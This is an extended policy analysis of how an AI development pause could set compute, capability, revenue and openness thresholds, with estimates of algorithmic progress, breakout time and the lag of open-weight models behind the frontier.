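A rule based on capability would exempt developers of weak models, however much those models cost to train, but would cover a small lab that distilled a dangerous model on a modest budget. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever supported such a rule in 2023. They called for international oversight of superintelligence but wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold, and warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as The Decoder reported.

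By 2026 OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", as Lehane (2026) wrote for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published plans in June for testing frontier models, but they disagreed about what should follow a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse deployments of models that failed the tests. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so only the power to block would matter for these models, and their developers would have to pass the tests before publishing.

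Amodei's November essay extends this approach from release to training. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the details. Amodei prefers blocking individual models to capping compute. An agency, which he suggests could be the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set capability thresholds and matching safety and security requirements. It could block the training or deployment of a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. He would initially set the waiting period for recursive self-improvement at perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones, probably with exceptions for safety and security work. If the new model was open-weight, its developer would presumably have to withhold the weights for the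 same period, since anyone who downloaded them could ignore the restriction.

In the same essay, Amodei assures smaller companies that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". "Disproportionately" still allows some duties for everyone else. A critic quoted by Hot Air alleges that sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists used a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cover models well below the current frontier. That allegation is unconfirmed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, complains instead that Anthropic's lobbying has been too weak. According to Common Dreams, he noted that the only bill its lobbyists had promoted would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. If both critics are right, the draft covered more developers than the essay implies but gave the government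 less power over them.

Altman and Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports the proposal's two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. To measure capability, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other tests.

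The idea came from Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed common limits eight days earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not specify what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. The later essay did not settle this either, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it also does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on standards, whereas Amodei wants a law. Open developers cannot tell whether either plan would affect them until someone chooses a number.

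The Sanders–Casar bill describes the capability it would ban in very broad terms. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could "easily be modified" to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. Matching human performance would be enough under this definition, although superintelligence usually means something far beyond human ability, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, had described systems that "surpass human intelligence". The summary does not specify which people or how many tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify.

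The phrase about easy modification matters particularly for open-weight models, because anyone can modify them. A developer might have to consider both what its model can do and what a skilled stranger could turn it into in a week. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The bill's temporary pause applies to "advanced AI", which the summary does not define, so it could mean the next model from OpenAI or any new language model.

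### Measuring a model before it exists

A rule about release can depend on tests of the finished model, but a rule against training has to rely on a forecast made beforehand or on checks during the run.

Perplexity is attractive because developers can forecast it fairly well. Suppose a text has *n* tokens and the model gives the correct token at each position *i* a probability *pᵢ*. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

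A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity. The average inside the brackets, including the minus sign, is called the loss. Developers already minimise it in pretraining and see its value at every step. They can also predict the loss of a much larger run by training a series of small models, plotting how the loss falls and extending the curve. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

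In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted one such curve to their own models:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is again the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For the planned model in the previous section, with 50 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of about 1.86 and a perplexity of 6.4. With ten times the compute, divided evenly between more parameters and more text, the perplexity would be about 6.1. Those figures apply to one team's data and methods, and to models that use all their parameters for every token, but they show how fine the scale is. Two models could differ greatly in cost and ability while their perplexities differed by only 5%. A regulator would have to fix the test text and the method of measurement very precisely.

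Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, Diario TI reports. The second problem is more serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Labs now put a lot of effort into such training, so two models with equal perplexity could pose very different dangers. Companies also normally want the best possible score on a test, but under a ceiling, a company close to the limit would want a worse one, and it is easy to make a model predict text badly.

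Evaluators could instead test the model during training, when developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They could examine one after each quarter of the planned compute and stop the run if they found a forbidden capability. But a checkpoint from pretraining is a raw text predictor. Evaluators would have to post-train it to learn what it could become, and they might do this less well than the developer or a later user would. By the time a checkpoint failed the tests, the dangerous model would already exist as a file on the developer's servers. Evaluators could reduce this risk by stopping the run well before they expected the model to become dangerous, but they would need a good forecast of when that would happen.

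Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval, Common Dreams reports. Their objection is strongest for dangers that evaluators don't know how to test for, and weaker for known ones, such as the ability to break into computer systems. A test that finds such an ability can at least justify stopping, though a test that doesn't find it proves much less.

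This uncertainty could also harm small developers. If regulators set the threshold low to allow for poor forecasts, they would block safe models. If they required everyone to prove that a model was below the threshold, the ten-person lab with its court records would need a safety evaluation before it could fine-tune anything. A capability rule would spare such labs in practice only if most of them did not have to test their models.

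### Exempting open models

The EU AI Act partly exempts open-source developers. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on their models, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still meet the other duties, which cover copyright and training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies with many users. By this standard, Meta's Llama licences do not qualify, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. A developer also cannot charge for the model. It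 does not have to publish the training data itself, so this definition of open source is looser than the strict one.

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An open model above that threshold has to meet the same requirements as a closed one. Olmo 2 32B is well below the threshold and has a permissive licence, so it qualifies for the exemption.

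Exempting open developers from documentation rules makes sense because they already publish much of the required information. Exempting them from a pause would be harder to justify. A company could promise to release a model, train it under the exemption and then keep it closed. If it kept its promise, the exemption would have encouraged it to release a frontier model that nobody could recall.

The exemption for open models would also cover some frontier models. According to an article quoted by Hot Air, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2026, scored only 0.6 points below OpenAI's closed flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on one index. A single index is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable, but it is enough to show that an open model isn't necessarily harmless.

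Open models also differ greatly in size. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. The paper also compares two models from the spring of 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and DeepSeek published an updated version of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that you can't judge how capable a model is by whether its developer published it. It doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4, because those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

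### Tiered release

For this reason, Özcan and colleagues reject the choice between open and closed and propose several levels of access. Most models would remain available for anyone to download. If a model exceeded a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would give the weights only to researchers with verified credentials, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

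National AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. A developer would have to make the case that its model was safe enough for the level of access it wanted. It could do this with a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about a system to evidence. Existing open models could stay online if they were still low-risk by a credible standard.

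The proposal improves on the EU exemption by requiring more evidence of safety for wider access. But it would not pause development, because a developer could train the world's most powerful model and use it internally, and would satisfy the rules by never releasing it. Tiered release addresses misuse by outsiders, but many advocates of a pause fear what could happen inside the company.

The middle levels are also less open than they sound. The ten-person lab wants to change a model and publish the result, but neither a sandbox nor restricted access for researchers is likely to allow that. A single leak would also make a restricted model permanently open. Özcan and colleagues recommend research into safeguards that survive fine-tuning, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, but acknowledge that these methods are at an early stage. For now, developers could safely publish only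 models that would not be very dangerous even without safeguards.

### Comparing the lines

The next table compares the lines as if each were the only test in a pause.

| Line | Catches wrongly | Misses | When it can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Expensive models with modest abilities | Capable models that were cheap to train, including distilled ones | Before training |
| Revenue | Large companies with ordinary models | Rich start-ups with few sales | Before training |
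| Revenue and AI spending together | Large companies that spend heavily on ordinary models | The same start-ups, until they have enough sales | Before training |
| Capability | Safe models whose dangers a forecast or test exaggerates | Abilities that evaluators overlook or that later users add | With confidence only after training |
| Exemption for open models | Closed models with modest abilities | Frontier models with published weights | At release |

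Capability comes closest to what pause advocates care about, but regulators can't measure it in time to prevent training. The tests they can apply in time describe the budget or the company rather than the model. A pause would therefore probably need two stages. Developers above a compute threshold could be required to submit forecasts and let evaluators examine checkpoints, and those whose models reached a capability threshold could be required to stop. Company size would be useful mainly for deciding how much a developer had to report, and openness for deciding what happened after training.

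The EU already combines the two in a limited way by letting developers contest the presumption of systemic risk. Under a two-stage pause, the ten-person lab would almost always stay below the compute threshold and never need a test. A developer who had found a way to build a dangerous model with very little compute would also stay below the threshold and go untested. Regulators could lower the threshold to catch that developer, but they would then have to test many more harmless models.

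## Why a fixed compute line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding better network designs, cleaner training text and more effective kinds of post-training, so a later developer can match an earlier model with less compute. A compute line that separates the frontier from everyone else when a pause begins will gradually stop doing so. Estimates of how soon differ widely because nobody knows precisely how fast training methods improve.

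### How fast the requirement falls

If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor g every year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, it takes t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln g years to fall from C₀ to C₁. A fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6, 1.7 years if g is 16 and 1.1 years if g is 60. All four values of g are published estimates. If chip rental prices stayed constant, the training run would then cost a hundredth as much.

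The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They took a loss formula like the one in the previous section and let its terms for model size and amount of text shrink with the calendar year, so a newer model counts as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or falls to roughly a third each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, and skill at predicting Wikipedia is an indirect sign of skill at tasks such as writing software.

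Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, arrived at 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It combined many benchmarks into one capability score, S, for each model. Among models trained by the same methods, the score rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

S = k × ln F + b.

In this formula, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Epoch had enough data to estimate k for only three families of models, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so g = exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Small errors in k change g a great deal. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a g of 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 models a g of 20, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress,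 to 50.

The figures of 16 and 60 both come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses a more direct method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it takes the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line through their compute over time. Compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold in an average using the author's own weights. Each line passes through only a few models, and the individual rates range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. As a check, the post compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer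 model reasons at length before it answers, and it costs more to run.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* called the method unreliable because its results vary so widely. The commenter declined the author's offer of a bet on the outcome but gave a forecast fairly close to the author's. The commenter expected the compute needed to match one leading DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year, while the author expected 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

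The three estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure includes the benefits of post-training, which Ho and colleagues leave out, and distilled models, which Epoch excluded where it could identify them. Developers may also train their models towards well-known benchmarks, which makes progress on those benchmarks look faster than progress in general. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and estimates a rate of about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Its author concedes that one of his earlier estimates wrongly treated every lab's methods as equally good, which could have distorted it badly. A rate of 1 is hard to believe, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge with about the same training compute, and that comparison alone implies a rate of 2 to 5. Amodei's guess in 2025 was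 about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Designing a pause requires both the high and the low estimates. MIRI's post measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once one developer has reached it. Its high rates are a guide to when small labs could train something like today's frontier models. A pause also has to prevent capabilities that nobody has reached. A developer aiming for one of those has no stronger model to distil from and no proof that a method will work, so the lower rates are probably a better guide to how long a fixed compute line would keep such capabilities out of reach.

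### Gains without a large pretraining run

Compute thresholds in Europe and California include post-training, and the MIRI draft treaty gives it a separate limit. But the same amount of compute can improve a model's capabilities far more in post-training than in pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as conventional models with ten times the training compute. Another study in its survey found that a single post-training improvement usually raised performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times.

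Outsiders know little about how much compute developers now use for post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* puts it at probably less than a tenth of pretraining compute for most models in its dataset, though xAI's Grok 4 used a lot. Epoch AI finds too little public data to work out a trend. The rounded estimates for DeepSeek in the section on compute imply that turning V3 into R1 added about a third to the total compute.

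Even a small share of compute spent on post-training could matter under a strict limit. A lab could pretrain a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and post-train it with 9 × 10²², staying below both prohibition thresholds in the MIRI draft. If the tenfold gain held, the model would match a conventional one trained with about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least on those science and mathematics tests.

Reasoning models also improve when they run for longer, and the training total doesn't include this compute. The 100-billion-parameter model from the first section uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a million tokens of reasoning on one problem takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one five-millionth of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. The developer may have complied with every limit before a user gets this extra capability.

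Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that nearly every major law on frontier AI assumes that bigger pretraining runs are the main source of new capability. While that was true, regulators could watch a few large companies and roughly predict what each run would produce. If bigger runs stopped bringing much improvement, Caputo expects that chips would become easier to get and many more developers would reach the highest level that pretraining alone allows. They would then compete to get past it by less predictable means, leaving regulators with more companies to watch and less warning. Caputo suggests counting all the compute used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies could report customers whose inference compute passed some threshold, although this would mean finding out what the customers were doing. Reporting could also miss dangerous uses that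 took too little compute to stand out.

Developers are still scaling up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that training compute for the largest models had grown about fivefold a year. But Caputo's legal argument does not depend on pretraining having reached its limit, because a cap on training does not cover later gains from inference. Those gains may still favour companies with many chips. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that if dangerous capability required a great deal of inference, only large clusters could supply that much, and inspectors would already be monitoring them.

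This gap is partly good news for open developers, because the ten-person lab could get better results from a model it already has by letting it reason longer. But if regulators closed the gap by monitoring inference, their rules could cover anyone who runs a model, including people who never train one.

### Leaving the line or lowering it

A cap on training compute stops the largest runs from growing, but developers can still improve their methods. On Epoch's scale, the best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) with training compute held constant. GPT-5 scores 1.05 points more than the original GPT-4, a gain that took nearly two and a half years. At 0.3 points a year, companies held to a fixed amount of compute would take about three and a half years to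 match it. A fixed compute line is therefore closer to a slowdown than to a pause.

To keep a capability out of reach, regulators would have to lower the line by the same factor g each year. The next table shows how long a line starting at 10²⁶ FLOP would take to reach each of four lower levels.

| The line falls to | Who is there | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ | The Swiss universities' Apertus 70B | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
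| 10²⁴ | Just below the Allen Institute's Olmo 2 32B | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²³ | Academic groups and research non-profits | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 10²² | Anyone with sixteen H100s and two weeks to spare | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

At the start, the line is above every open model in the earlier table that has a training compute estimate. Even at the slowest of these rates, within three years it would be illegal for the Swiss universities to train a successor to Apertus that was no more ambitious than the original. They and everyone who had downloaded the original could still keep it.

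If the line stays fixed, developers will eventually be able to train models with forbidden capabilities while staying below it. Barnett writes that as methods improve, the training threshold has to come down, and clusters too small to monitor also become able to train dangerous models. If a single consumer graphics card could train such a model, Barnett writes, regulating compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett expects that restraints lasting more than a few months would also need some limits on research.

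The promise to open developers is much easier to keep in a six-month pause than in an open-ended one, because the requirement has less time to fall. Over six months, it would fall by a factor of 1.7 at the slowest of these rates and 2.4 at a rate of 6. A modest safety margin could cover either drop, but at the highest rate the requirement would fall nearly eightfold.

### Would progress slow during a pause?

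The calculations above assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate, but a pause might slow that improvement. Researchers usually test a new idea by training models with it, so they need compute for experiments as well as for the final run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this by making the rate of progress depend on the amount of experimental compute and on how hard new ideas have become to find. In that model, less experimental compute slows progress, so the compute line would stay useful for longer.

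The model deliberately omits researchers and treats compute as the only input that matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as an open question that depends on how far more or better research labour, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of compute. A cap on the size of each run would not necessarily reduce the compute available for experiments. A company barred from starting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could use the same chips for a thousand experiments of 10²³ FLOP, and would have a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute. To slow the research, a pause would have to restrict the total supply of chips or the experiments.

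A stronger reason to expect a slowdown is that some improvements help much more in large runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

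Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the scale of 2023 models and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, measured against the LSTM. Two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, so large developers had benefited far more than small ones.

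If this is right, much of the measured progress came from companies moving to larger runs, where methods they already had worked better. A cap would stop that, and developers below the line could improve their results only through new methods. Methods that help only at large scale would also be harder to find, because nobody could run the tests that reveal them. A compute line might then last much longer than we would expect from a rate of 6 or 16.

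The evidence for this is thin at the scales a pause would affect. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the result depends on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data or post-training, or any innovations after 2023. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most recent gains, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A cap would not obviously stop developers from preparing better data. So a cap would probably slow progress below the line, but there is no good basis for estimating how much.

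### Reviewing the line on a schedule

Regulators could review the line every year instead of predicting how fast it will go out of date. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. They also expect that by the time it does, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a more capable model than it did when they wrote, perhaps much more capable.

A review still needs an estimate of g. After two years, a line that began at 10²⁶ should stand at 1.1 × 10²⁵ if g is 3, and at 2.8 × 10²² if g is 60. The higher line would allow nearly all the open models in the earlier table, while the lower one would forbid training a new model small enough to run on a phone. Regulators could narrow the range by measuring how much compute developers had needed to match existing models, but this would not work for a forbidden capability, because nobody would have trained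 a model that had it.

Existing laws also mostly provide for raising compute thresholds, while a pause needs a threshold that can be lowered. Legislators tend to want reporting thresholds to rise as ordinary models grow, and the FRONTIER Act's thresholds could only rise. If the threshold for a pause could be lowered, open developers could never be sure that a planned project would still be legal when they were ready to start. A lab that takes a year to raise money and prepare data would be especially at risk. Regulators could promise long notice of any change, but the threshold would then be out of date during the notice period.

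### Breakout time

Nuclear arms control offers another way to set the line. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country's breakout time, the time it would need to get a bomb, at a year or more, so that other governments could respond if it broke the rules. A September 2026 proposal would define an AI pause in the same way, by how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. It counts a model as dangerous if it could take control from humans, fully automate AI research, or help people carry out mass-casualty attacks.

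A simplified calculation shows what determines the interval. Say a dangerous capability would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, methods improve sixfold a year, and a violator has hidden 1,000 H100s. At half of peak speed, those chips perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations a year, so a run that began today would take 64 years. The violator would do better to wait for cheaper methods. Waiting t years shortens the run to 64/6ᵗ years, for a total of

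t + 64/6ᵗ.

A project with 1,000 chips would finish soonest, in about 3.2 years, by waiting 2.6 years for better methods before starting. With 10,000 chips, the shortest total would be 1.9 years. If methods stopped improving, waiting would gain nothing and the project with 1,000 chips would take the full 64 years, which is why advocates of a long pause want to restrict research too.

The proposal asks for a breakout time of at least two to three years, so that some time would probably remain even if the estimate were badly wrong. The authority could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or the number of chips each organisation may hold. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority could order companies to destroy their most capable models and lower the permitted capability. If someone published an open-weight model above the permitted capability,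 the authority would cut the chip limit for everyone. In the example, a published model that reduced the remaining work tenfold would shorten the breakout time by about 1.3 years, and the authority would have to cut the violator's chips tenfold to restore it.

The proposal avoids one weakness of a fixed line by treating compute, methods and published models as parts of the same problem. But it relies on a forecast that is even more uncertain than the rate it replaces. Nobody knows how much training a dangerous model needs, whereas inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and know how much a bomb needs. AI systems that help with research could also shorten the interval in ways that are hard to predict.

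Open developers would face problems from the first day, because existing open models might already leave less time than the target. The proposal assumes that fully automated AI research is one or two years away at the current pace, and that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to eight months. A team starting from the best open model would therefore need between about a year and a half and a little under three years to get there. The proposal favours deleting GPT-6 and the newest versions of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but nobody could delete every copy of an open model, so the authority would have to restrict chips to make up the shortfall in time.

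One developer's release could also reduce how much compute all other developers were allowed to use. The ten-person lab would probably have too few chips to reach the limit, but the cloud companies it rents from would reach it much sooner, so the lab might find less capacity to rent and pay more for it. Other developers and their governments would then have a strong reason to prevent a risky release.

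An authority might also want to stop some releases that its compute limit permits. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so an authority that might later have to lower the limit would have reason to set a lower one for open-weight models than for closed ones from the start.

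## What happens to open models when the frontier stops

The promise to open developers depends on their models being able to stay outside a pause without defeating it. At first this would be easy, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. But in a pause of more than a year or so, open developers would probably reach the level where the large companies had stopped. Regulators would then have to stop them too or let them go past it.

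### How far open models trail

Epoch AI has made the most systematic measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, using its capability index, scaled here so that GPT-5 scores 150. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which no model had been clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

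This test favors open models. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of their data, and they counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the margins of error overlap, so the test may count the two as equal. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, so the true lag may be longer.

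On average, the best open model was 8 points behind. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is close to the result of the stricter test.

All these figures measure how long open developers took to match an older closed model, but the effect of a freeze depends on how long they will need to match today's best one. *How far behind are open models?* illustrates the difference with DeepSeek's R1, which passed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. That could be the gap when OpenAI released its model or when DeepSeek caught up, and the two may differ. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index after only 3.4 months. By then, Anthropic's Fable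 5 was nine points ahead of both.

The lag also varies by skill. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 roughly matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro roughly matched one released five months earlier. AISI also gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was new.

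AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be gaining. But it regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few simulations, and they lack the active defenders that a real network would have. Neither open model had matched the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

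Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on the 27th. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided among 896 experts of which 16 are active at a time, and it came third on the Artificial Analysis index. Nathan Lambert, who used to build Olmo models at the Allen Institute, estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that open models' lag behind the frontier had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had used R1 for anything economically valuable, whereas K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

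Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted K3 with Amodei's statement, ten weeks earlier, that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because K3 had approached the closed models on general benchmarks, while Amodei was describing cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October measurement that puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months, at the lower end of Amodei's range.

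| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
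| Interconnects, Lambert's judgement, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Best tested | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

In the newest general comparison, mentioned earlier, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on a single index in November. Together, the measurements suggest that open models lag the frontier by roughly four to seven months, with a shorter lag on popular benchmarks and a longer one on less familiar tests.

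### A freeze at today's frontier

Suppose the closed companies stopped today and open developers kept improving at the speed the frontier has set since 2024. They would make up 8 points in about seven months. More generally, if the lag is L months and open developers move at a fraction s of their former speed, they need

T = L / s

months to reach the frozen level.

Open developers are normally trying to catch up with leaders who keep improving their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that understood a closed model's methods on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version, while the leaders made further progress. A freeze would remove this handicap. But open developers would also lose whatever they learn from the leaders' continuing progress, so s would probably be less than 1.

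The AI Futures Project put the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months in August 2026, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. By the formula above, this implies that Chinese developers would move at between one third and two thirds of their former speed. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, although Chinese developers and open-weight developers aren't the same group. The estimated lead is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

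If open models are seven months behind when the frontier stops, their developers would need 10.5 months to catch up at two thirds of their previous speed, or 21 months at one third. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would probably end before then, but an open-ended pause of the kind PauseAI wants would last long enough for them to catch up.

Leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so the best existing model may be more capable than any the public can see. If regulators set the limit at the level of an unreleased model, open developers would have further to go to reach it than if the limit were set at the best public model. Once they matched the best public model, they would also have no stronger one to learn from.

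### How much open developers learn from closed models

The year in the AI Futures Project's estimate depends on how much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods discovered in America. Compute spending gives a reason to think the share is large. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If China is only a few months behind, something must be making up for much of that difference.

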